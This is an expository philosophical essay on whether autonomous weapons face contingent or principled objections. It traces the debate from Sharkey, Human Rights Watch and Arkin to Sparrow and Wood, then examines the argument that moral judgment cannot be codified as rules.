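# Objections of principle to autonomous weapons, and whether moral judgment can be written as rules

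## What is an autonomous weapon, and when is an objection to it one of principle?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have used such guns for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and many kinds of increasingly autonomous systems are widely used in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Some people object to these weapons because they expect them to make mistakes, such as taking a farmer for a fighter or firing on someone who has already put his hands up. Others think it would be wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill even if it never made such a mistake. One argument for that view starts from the claim that nobody can write moral judgment down as rules for a machine to follow. Better engineering would answer the first objection. Whether it could answer other objections depends on what kind they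 are, which the people making them often leave unclear.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is defined by what it does, regardless of its appearance or internal design. The standard wording comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy: a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Selecting means choosing an individual target, or a specific group of targets, to attack, and engaging means attacking. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, and the campaign group Human Rights Watch use variants of this definition, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*. Governments have never agreed on a wording for treaty talks, but the core description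 of what the weapon does seems fairly stable.

The definition is also broad enough to include some weapons that use no artificial intelligence, as the Turkish news site Anews points out. It doesn't cover every armed drone, since a pilot may be making all the decisions from a distance. With every weapon it does cover, the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.

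The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War (the Department of Defense is now also called the Department of War) 90 days to update the American directive. The deadline was in early September, and no revision seems to have been published, so the January 2023 wording is still the one to use.

Soldiers and lawyers usually classify weapons as having a human in, on or out of the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these labels to the US defense department's own categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. This includes a missile that steers itself to the tank its gunner picked and a weapon sent against one particular formation of tanks. It excludes a weapon set to attack any tank of a certain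 model, because the operator has chosen a type of target rather than a specific target or group. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can call it off. With a human out of the loop, it does the same without needing anyone to watch.

The department counts weapons with a human on the loop as autonomous, since they too can strike without any input after activation. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, calls on-the-loop systems semi-autonomous but concedes that they differ from out-of-the-loop systems only in degree. Its example is a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving inside a given area. The commander can always turn the gun off, but armies use such guns where no person could react in time, so the off switch gives less control than it seems to. The department's definition is more useful for the moral argument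 because it draws the line where a human stops picking the target.

The directive requires the department's weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a human must stay in the loop, although people take it to. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained in a March briefing for Congress that somebody must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, after which it may operate autonomously.

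The hardware alone doesn't always show whether a weapon is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, and its chief executive said in 2023 that in practice the operator makes the final call on each attack. Whether the Altius is autonomous or semi-autonomous therefore depends on what its users let it do. The article also describes a case that the directive leaves open. A commander approves a strike on a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter in the twenty minutes before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether a human has selected those targets.

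American planners expect the human role to shrink. Targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg News report. That would move the human from being in the loop to being on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

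The definition covers very different weapons. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that dates from the early 1990s, can detect enemy radar transmitters and destroy them by flying into them, without anyone having chosen the particular radar. A hypothetical example is a small armed robot that a platoon sends into a town to clear it house by house. It works out who is a fighter, notices when a fighter surrenders, and judges whether a shot through a wall would put too many neighbours at risk, all better than the best infantryman alive. Both are autonomous weapons, but the Harpy only has to recognise a signal, while the robot has to make what we would ordinarily call moral decisions about people. The philosophical objections are mainly about weapons like the robot.

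### Three rules from the law of war

The robot would largely have to get right the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. The wording below comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may target only combatants and military objects, never civilians. It also forbids firing without aiming at a specific military target. An attack can comply with this rule even if civilians die.

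Proportionality limits those deaths by forbidding an attack if the civilian harm one should expect would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". So an army may bomb an ammunition depot knowing that the blast could kill someone living nearby, but may not bring down a full apartment block to kill a single sentry. The treaty does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify.

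A person is hors de combat (French for "out of the fight") if he has surrendered, been captured, or is too wounded or sick to defend himself. Nobody may attack him unless he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. A wounded soldier who keeps shooting is still a lawful target. The protection covers anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat, so an attacker who failed to notice the evidence in front of him has no excuse.

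### Sorting the objections

An objection to autonomous weapons is contingent if it would lapse once the technology or the circumstances improved enough, and one of principle if it would still count against the weapons however well they performed. Many objections can be read as either kind, so it helps to have a test.

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), by the philosophers Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, gives a test for whether an objection is "deontological". Deontological moral theories hold that we must sometimes do less than the best, because some ways of bringing about good results are wrong. Suppose that an autonomous weapon achieves a just aim with the fewest possible casualties among civilians, one's own troops and enemy troops. If the objection still counts against using the weapon, it must be about something other than results, and so it is deontological.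 The test includes enemy troops because otherwise a complaint about needless enemy deaths would pass, even though it is a complaint about results.

The first objection is that the weapon misidentifies civilians. An anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, for example, might well attack a bulldozer. This objection is contingent, because it no longer applies in the thought experiment, where the weapon has caused as few civilian deaths as possible. Skerker and colleagues think that armies might avoid the problem quite soon by restricting where the weapons operate, and in the longer run by building better ones. The objection is easily mistaken for one of principle because the rule against killing civilians is itself a serious moral principle. Many philosophers hold that deliberately killing civilians is wrong whatever good comes of it, and Skerker and colleagues admit in a footnote that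 it is idiosyncratic to treat the rule as a goal that a weapon can meet more or less well, as they do. But the principle condemns autonomous weapons only if they kill civilians, and whether they do is a factual question about the weapons. The same paper shows how easily the two kinds of objection are confused, since it lists the worry about distinction and proportionality among the "principled" objections in its opening pages and sets it aside as technical a few pages later.

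The possibility of hacking is contingent as well. An enemy who takes over the weapon can turn it on a crowd or on its owners, which is a terrible result, but a result all the same, and the thought experiment excludes it. One might reply that no computer will ever be perfectly secure. That may be true, and it would make the objection permanent without making it one of principle, since what it fears is still the damage that a captured weapon would do. (Remotely piloted drones run much the same risk, which is another reason to doubt that autonomy is the real target of the complaint.)

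An objection to autonomous weapons can be permanent without being one of principle. If someone proved that machines will always misjudge proportionality, we would have a reason against these weapons that no engineer could remove, but it would rest entirely on the bad outcomes of those misjudgments. The claim that moral judgment cannot be written as rules can be read as either kind of objection. It may mean that a machine without such judgment will eventually kill the wrong people, or that something is wrong even when it kills only those whom a good soldier would have killed.

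The third objection is that the weapon cannot grasp what a life is worth. Skerker and colleagues hold this view themselves. They argue that understanding the value of a human life takes the experience of having projects of one's own and a sense of one's own mortality, which artificial agents lack, and they base an argument about what soldiers consent to on this claim. Even if the robot in the town performed flawlessly, shooting only fighters and no more of them than it had to, that would not give it this understanding, so the objection passes the test.

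An objection that passes this test doesn't depend on the weapon's results, but it may still be a bad objection. The belief that it is wicked to fight with machines on a Sunday would pass too. Someone who objects to the weapon's lack of understanding still has to show that this lack wrongs somebody or makes the killing worse in some other way. The phrase "however well they performed" also improves only the weapon's results, not its mind. If engineers one day built a machine that had projects and a sense of its own mortality, this objection would no longer apply to it. It would still have been an objection of principle, because such an objection only has to survive better performance, and that machine would be a different kind of thing.

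### Principle does not mean "never"

An objection of principle to autonomous weapons need not be an absolute prohibition. Skerker and colleagues first describe a deontological objection as one that would "count against" the weapons even with the best outcomes, but two sentences later as one that would "morally prohibit" deploying them. The weaker claim fits their paper better, because they also decline to say whether such objections outweigh the good that the weapons might do. If the objections prohibited deployment by definition, that question would already be settled.

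Philosophers call the weaker kind of objection a pro tanto reason, meaning one that always carries some weight but that other reasons can outweigh. For example, if you have promised to meet a friend and on the way you find someone bleeding in the road, you should stop and help. Your promise still counts, though, and you owe your friend an explanation for breaking it. Similarly, suppose the robot would clear the town at the cost of two civilian lives and a human platoon would cost twenty. Someone who thinks it matters that the robot cannot value life may still send it in, and regret having to. Only someone who takes the objection to be absolute must refuse to send it in, however many lives it would save.

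A contingent objection can be decisive for as long as it applies. If the only available weapons would shoot half the people who tried to surrender, that would be reason enough not to use them, even if a later model might do better.

### Codifiable

Something is codifiable if one can state it in full as a finite set of rules that people can apply without further moral judgment. A tax table is an example. You find the row for your income and read off what you owe, and a clerk who thinks the tax unjust will get the same figure as one who approves of it. It is harder to write rules for whether to tell a colleague, the week after her father's funeral, about a mistake in a report she was proud of. There are rules of thumb, such as waiting a few days or telling her in private, but it is easy to find cases they don't fit. The report may go to the client tomorrow, or she may be someone who would hate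 to find out later that people had been sparing her. You have to judge which of these things matters most in her case, and it is hard to imagine a set of rules that would do that for you.

The last part of the definition, about further moral judgment, is the most important. "Be tactful" is a short, finite rule, but only a person who already has tact can follow it. The rule of proportionality also fits into a single sentence, but whoever applies it still has to decide what "excessive" means for the depot and the family living next to it.

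## Why did critics look beyond targeting errors and poor adaptability?

Early critics of autonomous weapons said that machines lack moral judgment, but they mostly feared that the machines would shoot the wrong people. Whether that fear is justified depends on how good the machines get, so the critics had to defend predictions about engineering. Some came to want an argument that didn't rely on such predictions.

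### The early case

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, was an early critic. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) worried that robots could not tell combatants from non-combatants or make sure the military advantage of an attack outweighed its civilian casualties.

He gave fuller reasons in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). A robot's sensors may show that something is a human being, he wrote, but not much more, and British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. A computer also needs a procedure written in a programming language, and nobody has a definition of "civilian" precise enough to write one. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as a person who is not a combatant. Even with good sensors, a robot would lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that soldiers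 rely on. The Harpy, a drone that flies into enemy radars, cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school.

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that will do the least harm to bystanders. The US military already had software for this, called bugsplat. If the target is near a school with 200 children, the software might find a bomb that kills only 50 of them. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which means weighing those 50 children against what the strike would achieve. Sharkey thought only an experienced and accountable human commander should make that decision.

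Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. In one example, a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and yells at them to stop. A human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but a machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it, and open fire.

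Other examples involve situations that change or that nobody foresaw. In one, a robot sentry has shot an intruder once, and he is on the ground. He may be faking, the blast may only have knocked him over, or he may have a slight wound that would let someone detain him quickly. He may also be too badly hurt to threaten anyone, in which case the sentry must not fire again. In another, an autonomous aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go, a school bus may drive into the scene, and the value of killing the leader may change with the course of the war. Programmers could not prepare the aircraft for every situation, so it would have to interpret events as they happened, and Human Rights Watch doubted that it could.

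These objections depend on technical limits that could change, although the critics often wrote as if the limits were permanent. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be beyond computation, but conceded in a footnote that an unexpected discovery could change his mind. Human Rights Watch wrote that robots "inherently lack" the human qualities they would need. It relied on an argument by the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello that a system without emotions cannot predict other people's emotions from its own. That may be true, but there are other ways to predict what people will do, as when someone who has never had children learns to recognize a frightened parent.

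In one of Human Rights Watch's examples, a child points a gun at a robot and the robot shoots him. The group accepts that this might be lawful, but a human soldier might think of his own children and hold his fire, then try to capture the child or go another way. So a machine that followed the law perfectly would still not satisfy Human Rights Watch. Even in this example, though, the group presents compassion mainly as a check on killing, and the child would also survive if a robot spared him for some other reason.

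### Arkin's comparison with human soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who had done research for the US Army, offered an answer to this kind of worry in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He thought that critics should compare the robot with the soldiers who fight wars. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers do. If they did, they would kill fewer civilians and destroy less property, even if they were imperfect.

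*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) lists Arkin's reasons. Robots will have better sensors and will combine information from many sources faster. They feel no fear or anger and need not share the biases that distort human decisions. Designers can also make a robot take more risks to be surer of its target. This last reason is probably the best, because it applies directly to the mother and her children. A soldier who sees a gun pointed at him has his own life to think about. A robot could wait to see whether the gun was a toy, and if it was wrong, the army would lose a machine. But the army would have to be willing to build robots that wait and to pay for the ones it lost.

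Human Rights Watch granted that these points had some merit, but it answered that emotions also restrain people, and that armies train soldiers hard to overcome a natural reluctance to kill. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and Arkin had some evidence about it.

The evidence came from a US Army survey of mental health among American troops in Iraq. It was the fourth in a series and the first to ask about battlefield ethics. Army medical experts surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between 28 August and 3 October 2006, according to Karama's *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007), a reposted news story. The Pentagon released the findings in May 2007.

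According to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that the statement they were given covered "all noncombatants", and that 41 percent of soldiers and 44 percent of Marines would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. A Common Dreams opinion piece (2007) adds that 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines said they would report a unit member for killing or injuring an innocent non-combatant. About 10 percent admitted to mistreating civilians themselves, through violence or by damaging their property.

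These figures weaken the view that human soldiers can be relied on to protect civilians. Karama quotes the acting Army Surgeon General as saying that soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants. This finding also supports Arkin's explanation, and anger is one of the things a robot would lack.

The survey's percentages do not describe American troops in general, however, because officials chose the units with the most exposure to combat, as HuffPost reported. Most of the questions were about attitudes, and someone who disagrees that all non-combatants deserve respect may still never hurt one. The 10 percent who admitted mistreatment include people who had only damaged property, while others may have done worse and not admitted it. The survey also does not show how a robot would have behaved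 on the same streets.

The question about reporting comrades may even support using unarmed robots instead. Arkin suggested that robots could monitor how the humans around them behaved. That would be useful where soldiers cover for each other, and a robot doesn't need a weapon to do it.

Sharkey replied that the misconduct of some soldiers doesn't show that machines would do better. He would rather spend the money on finding out where soldiers' moral reasoning fails, and on training and monitoring them better. He also objected to calling a robot "ethical". Suppose the owner of a care home saves money by letting the residents freeze, and the authorities make him install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical. Sharkey is right about the word, but Arkin's argument doesn't depend on it. Arkin claims that civilians would be safer with the robot than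 with soldiers, just as the residents are warmer with the thermostat than with the owner in charge.

### Two rounds between Arkin and his critics

Sparrow presents the debate up to 2016 as two rounds between Arkin and his critics. He thinks the critics won the first, which was about whether robots could make the distinctions that the ethics of war requires. A drone hunting armed men in Afghanistan would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and know that not everyone with a rifle is a fighter, since in many places men carry weapons as a matter of honour. It might find old tanks in playgrounds for children to climb on. A badly wounded, unconscious soldier may look to a computer much like one lying in ambush, and a warship whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat may look the same on radar as one that is ready to fight. To judge proportionality, the machine would also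 have to understand what a strike would contribute to the war and how the enemy would respond. Sparrow finds it hard to imagine a computer doing this without human-level general intelligence.

Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block unlawful attacks, and had suggested letting a human operator monitor the robot's reasoning and step in. Other writers suggested that a robot could ask for instructions whenever it met a case its programming could not resolve. Sparrow answers that a weapon that must keep contacting an operator loses two of its main military advantages, speed and the ability to fight without a radio link. It would also have to recognize when to ask. A machine that doesn't understand why a situation is morally difficult will often miss the difficulty, and so fail to ask for help when it needs it.

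Arkin did better in the second round of the debate. He could accept that robots would do badly in a crowded city and propose using them elsewhere. There are few civilians under the sea, and military objects are relatively easy to tell from civilian ones in air-to-air combat or in attacks on enemy artillery and air defences. Tanks usually look different from cars, both to the eye and on radar. If an army confined its weapons to a marked area containing only military objects, and destroying any of those objects would serve an important purpose, people would already have made most of the hard judgments.

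Surrender and injury remain a problem even there. Ships and tanks might carry a beacon to signal surrender, but that wouldn't help a crew too badly hurt to switch it on. Still, the critics had mostly described one kind of weapon in one setting, and Sparrow concludes that autonomous weapons are not "inherently indiscriminate" and might in some settings distinguish targets more reliably than people do.

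Arkin could also return to his comparison with human soldiers and say that a robot only has to do better than they do. Sparrow thinks this is probably the wrong standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because other soldiers kill three. He could have killed no civilians, so we may reasonably demand that of him, even if soldiers seldom live up to it. According to Sparrow, using a machine we expect to break the rules would be defensible only if nothing mattered except the number of civilian deaths.

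This is a good answer to the soldier who kills the two civilians, but less clearly to his commander. A commander who has to send either frightened nineteen-year-old soldiers or robots may expect some wrongful deaths either way. If the robots would cause fewer, he needs a reason to send the soldiers. One possible reason is that the soldiers would be responsible for their own crimes, while only the people who built or sent the robot could answer for its errors, but that is a different objection, about responsibility. Sparrow's demand for perfection is strict but still contingent in the sense used here, because a robot that never broke the rules would meet it.

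Some defenders have tried to support the comparison by appealing to what civilians want. The scholar Brian Williams argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Civilians might likewise prefer robots to soldiers. Sparrow replies that people who must choose between two armed threats they did not ask for have not freely agreed to either. Their preference is evidence about which option is less dangerous, so the argument still depends on counting casualties.

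### Nobody defends unlawful weapons

The early case was also weak because its opponents agreed with much of it. Human Rights Watch itself reports that supporters of autonomous weapons accept that the weapons would have to comply with the law of armed conflict. Arkin had written that the laws of war and the military's rules of engagement must constrain a robot before it may use lethal force. So if a critic shows that a certain robot would shoot people who surrender, Arkin can agree that nobody should use it. The critic then has to show that no robot will ever do better, or at least none that an army would want.

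The critics replied that armies would not wait. Human Rights Watch thought it very likely that advanced militaries would deploy the weapons before anyone knew whether machines could reason well enough. Sharkey feared that once one state gained an advantage from them, a state that was losing a war would use them too, whether or not they were ready. This seems to me one of the best arguments in the early literature, and it can justify a ban without any theory of moral judgment. But it depends on what governments will do under pressure. A government that tested its weapons honestly and kept those that failed out of service would have no reason, on this argument, to give up those that worked.

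### What counts as reliable enough

By 2025 the argument had moved on to what the law requires of a weapon. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published that December, Nathan Wood argues that critics have misread the principle, which applies to attacks and the people who carry them out. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either, and the law doesn't require it to. A commander has to know his weapon's weaknesses and not use it where they would lead to an unlawful attack.

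Wood's reading makes some of the old examples easier for a machine. The law protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so nobody has to guess what he is thinking. He can raise his hands or a white flag, an aircraft can waggle its wings, and a ship can lower its flag. Wood says that machines can reliably recognise such signals and that some existing systems already do. Where fighters wear no uniform, he would have the weapon hold its fire until someone commits a visibly hostile act. The weapon would overlook a lookout or a man directing mortar fire by phone, but it would also spare the mother running after her children. It might still fire on one of the children for aiming a toy gun, because it watches for guns aimed at its own side.

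Wounded soldiers are a harder case. Wood relies on a principle from the trials after the Second World War, that whether someone acted lawfully depends on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench may hear a man screaming and see that he has dropped his rifle. A pilot strafing the same trench can't, and he isn't legally required to. By the same principle, a weapon with poor sensors is not unlawful merely because it cannot recognise the wounded.

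That is uncomfortable, because an army might seem able to reduce its duties by buying weapons that detect less. The duty to take precautions limits this to some extent, since an attacker must choose the feasible means that will do the least harm to civilians. But the commander still has much discretion in judging what is feasible and how important the mission is.

Wood also gives an example in which this duty requires using the autonomous weapon. An enemy command centre in a city contains up to ten civilians, and destroying it is important enough to justify as many as twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so it would probably kill between three and five civilians. Wood concludes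 that using the bomb would be unlawful.

One might object that the bomb kills the cleaner because she is near a target, whereas the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood argues that this makes no legal difference, because the drone isn't an agent and can't attack anyone. Only the person who uses the weapon attacks, and his target is the command centre in both cases. I doubt this will satisfy anyone who shares the objection, since what troubles them is being shot because of a machine's mistake. The example also takes as given how many civilians the drone will kill in this building, which is what an actual commander would most need to know.

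That information is scarce. Wood gives no figures for how often the autonomous weapons used in Ukraine hit the wrong target, and he cites publications from 2016 and 2020 for the claim that machines can recognise uniforms. He also notes that most autonomous weapons now in use or development are meant to destroy equipment, such as tanks, ships and missiles. Even if they had a good record against those, we could infer little about how the armed robot would perform when clearing a town. Vehicles can also be hard for both people and machines to identify as targets, because Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian ones to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and move assault troops.

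Much of the disagreement about whether these weapons are reliable comes from different meanings of "reliable". For Sparrow, the standard we owe civilians may be perfection. Arkin asks for fewer violations than soldiers commit, and Wood asks whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission. A drone that kills one civilian in a hundred attacks fails Sparrow's test, may pass Arkin's, and passes Wood's only in some places. Better data would show how often the drone errs, but not which test to use.

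So the contingent objections still have force in 2025 and 2026, though less than the early critics hoped. They give good reasons to keep current autonomous weapons out of many places, especially towns where fighters dress like civilians, but they don't support the claim that such weapons are unlawful as a class.

### What the critics gained and what it cost

In 2012 Sharkey thought that machines might achieve some limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within the next fifty years. Thirteen years later Wood wrote that machines already recognised uniforms and gestures of surrender. This did not refute Sharkey's cautious prediction, but critics who rely on such predictions have to revise their case with each new generation of sensors and software. Critics who object on principle do not, and they can also explain why many people are still uneasy when told that a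 robot makes no mistakes.

Critics who turn to objections of principle need premises that many people reject. Almost everyone agrees that a weapon should not shoot civilians or people who have surrendered, so the early critics could take that for granted and argue about facts. People disagree about whether moral judgment can be written as rules, and about whether a correct killing can be wrong because of what the killer failed to understand. Sparrow, who turned from reliability to the claim that killing by robot disrespects its victims, admits that his case is much weaker than critics might like, because it depends partly on social convention. If an objection of principle is only a pro tanto reason, one that other reasons can outweigh, critics also have to explain why it should outweigh the lives of civilians whom the robot would save. They did not have this problem while they could say that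 the robot would kill more civilians.

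## How does the argument from uncodifiable moral judgment run?

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) defended the widespread aversion to autonomous weapons, but thought that other philosophers' arguments for it were often weak, partly because so many relied on faults that engineers might fix. They offered two objections of their own. The first is that a machine, however well engineered, cannot exercise moral judgment, because nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules. The second is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons.

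They had in mind weapons more advanced than the guns navies use against missiles, though still narrow in their abilities. Such a weapon might make targeting decisions that baffled its designers, yet be unable to play chess or diagnose an illness.

### The premises

John Danaher, a legal scholar, set out the argument in a few lines on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, in 2015. With its background assumption added as a first premise, it runs like this:

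1. Fighting a war well requires moral judgment.
2. A machine could exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment were codifiable.
3. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
4. So no machine can exercise moral judgment.

The first premise comes from just war theory, the branch of ethics about when and how to fight. It holds that people who fight must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An officer applying the rule of proportionality, for instance, has to decide which civilian deaths would be excessive. If a machine could have moral judgment only by having it written out as rules, and nobody can write it out, then the machine can't have it.

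Nothing follows yet about whether to use the weapons. A rifle has no moral judgment, and hardly anyone objects to rifles on that ground, because a soldier decides where to point it. To reach a conclusion about autonomous weapons, one has to add something like this:

5. It is wrong to let something that cannot exercise moral judgment choose whom to attack.
6. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons that choose whom to attack.

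Danaher mentions that further premises could lead to such a conclusion but doesn't state them. The conclusion follows from steps 4 and 5 alone, and the premise about fighting well is there to make step 5 plausible. The argument is one of principle only if step 5 doesn't depend on the mistakes such a machine would make.

### What the authors take from Dreyfus

Purves and colleagues say little to defend the premise that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if that judgment were codifiable. They think it follows because people build robots by writing step-by-step instructions. In support, they cite Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised artificial intelligence research for decades. Dreyfus thought the field depended on several doubtful assumptions, including that a computer could reproduce a complex human behaviour by using a system of formal rules.

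Against this, Dreyfus held that skilled people rely on a great deal of tacit knowledge, which they can use but can't state. A sergeant leading a patrol into a market might halt it because something feels wrong. Asked why, he might say that the shutters were down and the street was quiet. A recruit who took those two signs as his rule would halt on every public holiday. The sergeant could add exceptions for holidays and funerals, but he wasn't consulting any such list in the market, and if Dreyfus is right, no list he could write would let the recruit do what he does. Purves and colleagues apply this to moral deliberation. If a computer works only from a list, and no list contains what a morally competent person knows, the computer will lack moral judgment however long its list becomes.

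"Rule" has two meanings here, though. A computer follows rules in the sense that its program determines which calculation it does next, but the program need not contain moral principles such as "spare the wounded". Danaher points out that programmers can write instructions without stating those principles, as in machine learning, where a program infers its own rules from examples. He also mentions brain emulation, or copying the workings of a human brain in a computer. If it succeeded, the copy would judge as its original did, without anyone having to write moral rules. Danaher admits that emulation is in its infancy and might have limits.

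Purves and colleagues reply that only a small minority expect anyone to replicate a mind in this way, and that many philosophers regard certain thought experiments as conclusive objections to the idea. They cite, among others, Ned Block, who in 1978 imagined the population of China exchanging radio messages to duplicate the workings of a single brain. Block doubted that this arrangement would have any conscious experience, but he did not suppose that it would give different answers from the brain it copied. So unless moral judgment requires consciousness, his thought experiment does not help to show that a machine cannot exercise it. If moral judgment does require consciousness, it hardly matters whether it is codifiable, since even a complete set of rules might not make the machine conscious.

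The authors leave open what moral judgment requires. It might take consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to reach reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting one's principles and one's views about particular cases until they agree. They are confident that no programmed machine could have the required capacity, whichever it is. That is easier to believe of consciousness than of reflective equilibrium, since checking principles against cases and revising whichever seems less secure looks like something a program could at least attempt.

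### Why utilitarians and Kantians need judgment too

Well-known philosophers have defended the premise that moral judgment can't be codified. John McDowell argued that any code of conduct would sometimes give answers that strike us as wrong, and Jonathan Dancy argued that moral judgment doesn't need general principles at all. A defender of autonomous weapons might reject this premise and adopt a moral theory that has principles. Utilitarianism seems ideal for a machine because it has only one principle, which is to do whatever produces the most happiness overall.

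Purves and colleagues answer that utilitarians don't treat their theory as a substitute for judgment. They quote John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that nobody can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions, and that every moral creed leaves people some room to allow for circumstances. Brad Hooker, who thinks we should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, says that working out whether a rule applies can take attention to detail, imagination and interpretation. Samuel Scheffler adds that even if a moral theory supplied a decision procedure, people would need moral sensitivity to use it.

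Kantians test an action by asking whether they could will that everyone acted on its maxim, the principle behind the action. They have to state the maxim before they can apply the test, and that already takes judgment. Suppose a guard fires at a car that is speeding towards his checkpoint. His maxim may have been to defend himself against attackers, or to shoot at any driver who frightens him, and the test could give a different answer for each. Kantians also recognise imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, which leave each of us to decide whom to help and how much. W. D. Ross, who believed in several basic duties rather than one, said that when they conflict we can only study the situation until we form a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which matters most.

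These passages show that the main moral theories rely on the judgment of the people who use them, but they don't prove that nobody could write that judgment down as further rules. Mill's remark is about everyday rules, such as the one against lying, and he thought the principle of utility could settle conflicts between them. A utilitarian could also say that the hard part of applying that principle is predicting what will happen, which is a factual problem that machines may be good at solving. Someone would still have to decide how to compare one person's grief with another's relief, but it would take a further argument, like McDowell's or Dancy's, to show that no rule could make that comparison.

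Arandjelović argues in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’* that moral judgment resists codification because people are inconsistent. The same person judges similar cases differently, and different people disagree, so no set of rules could match all their verdicts. In his view, those who reject autonomous weapons on this ground demand more of machines than of humans. He is right that we shouldn't require a machine to reproduce our inconsistencies. But McDowell was writing about what a virtuous person would see, and the fact that many of us judge badly doesn't show that anyone could codify good judgment.

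### Three kinds of mistake

Even if the argument is sound up to step 4 and no machine can exercise moral judgment, a machine might still attack the wrong people less often than soldiers do. Purves and colleagues discuss this possibility and distinguish empirical, moral and practical mistakes, which Skerker and colleagues later illustrated with examples. A soldier who takes a camera for a gun makes an empirical mistake, because he has the facts wrong. An officer makes a moral mistake if he knows exactly who lives beside an ammunition depot and what destroying it would achieve, but weighs these considerations wrongly and reaches the wrong decision. A soldier makes a practical mistake when he has chosen correctly but reacts a moment too late, or is so tired that he misses and hits a bystander.

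The 2015 paper accepts that machines might make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people, partly because, as Arkin had argued, they can combine information faster. It expects this advantage to matter more as the pace of battle increases, and denies only that it would amount to moral judgment.

Danaher imagines a soldier who has sound moral judgment but is slow and often misreads the scene, and so picks a wrongful target 20 percent of the time. He also imagines a machine that has no moral judgment but picks a wrongful target only 5 percent of the time. Over 1,000 engagements, using the machine instead of the soldier would reduce wrongful attacks from 200 to 50. Danaher made up the percentages, and they don't measure how real soldiers or weapons perform.

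All the soldier's mistakes are empirical or practical, because the example stipulates that his moral judgment is sound. The machine's 50 mistakes could be of any kind. If in every case it had the facts right but fired where a person with good judgment would have held back, it would have made 50 moral mistakes and the soldier none. It would still have wrongfully attacked far fewer people than he did.

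This is a problem for the premise that fighting a war well requires moral judgment. If fighting well means making as few wrongful attacks as possible, a machine without moral judgment could fight better than a soldier who has it. Saving the premise requires another meaning of "well", for example that whoever fights must understand why his targets are legitimate. Purves and colleagues take roughly this route when they reply that just war theory requires those who fight to act for the right moral reasons, which is their other objection. The claim that moral judgment can't be codified is not, on its own, a reason to prefer the soldier's 200 wrongful attacks to the machine's 50.

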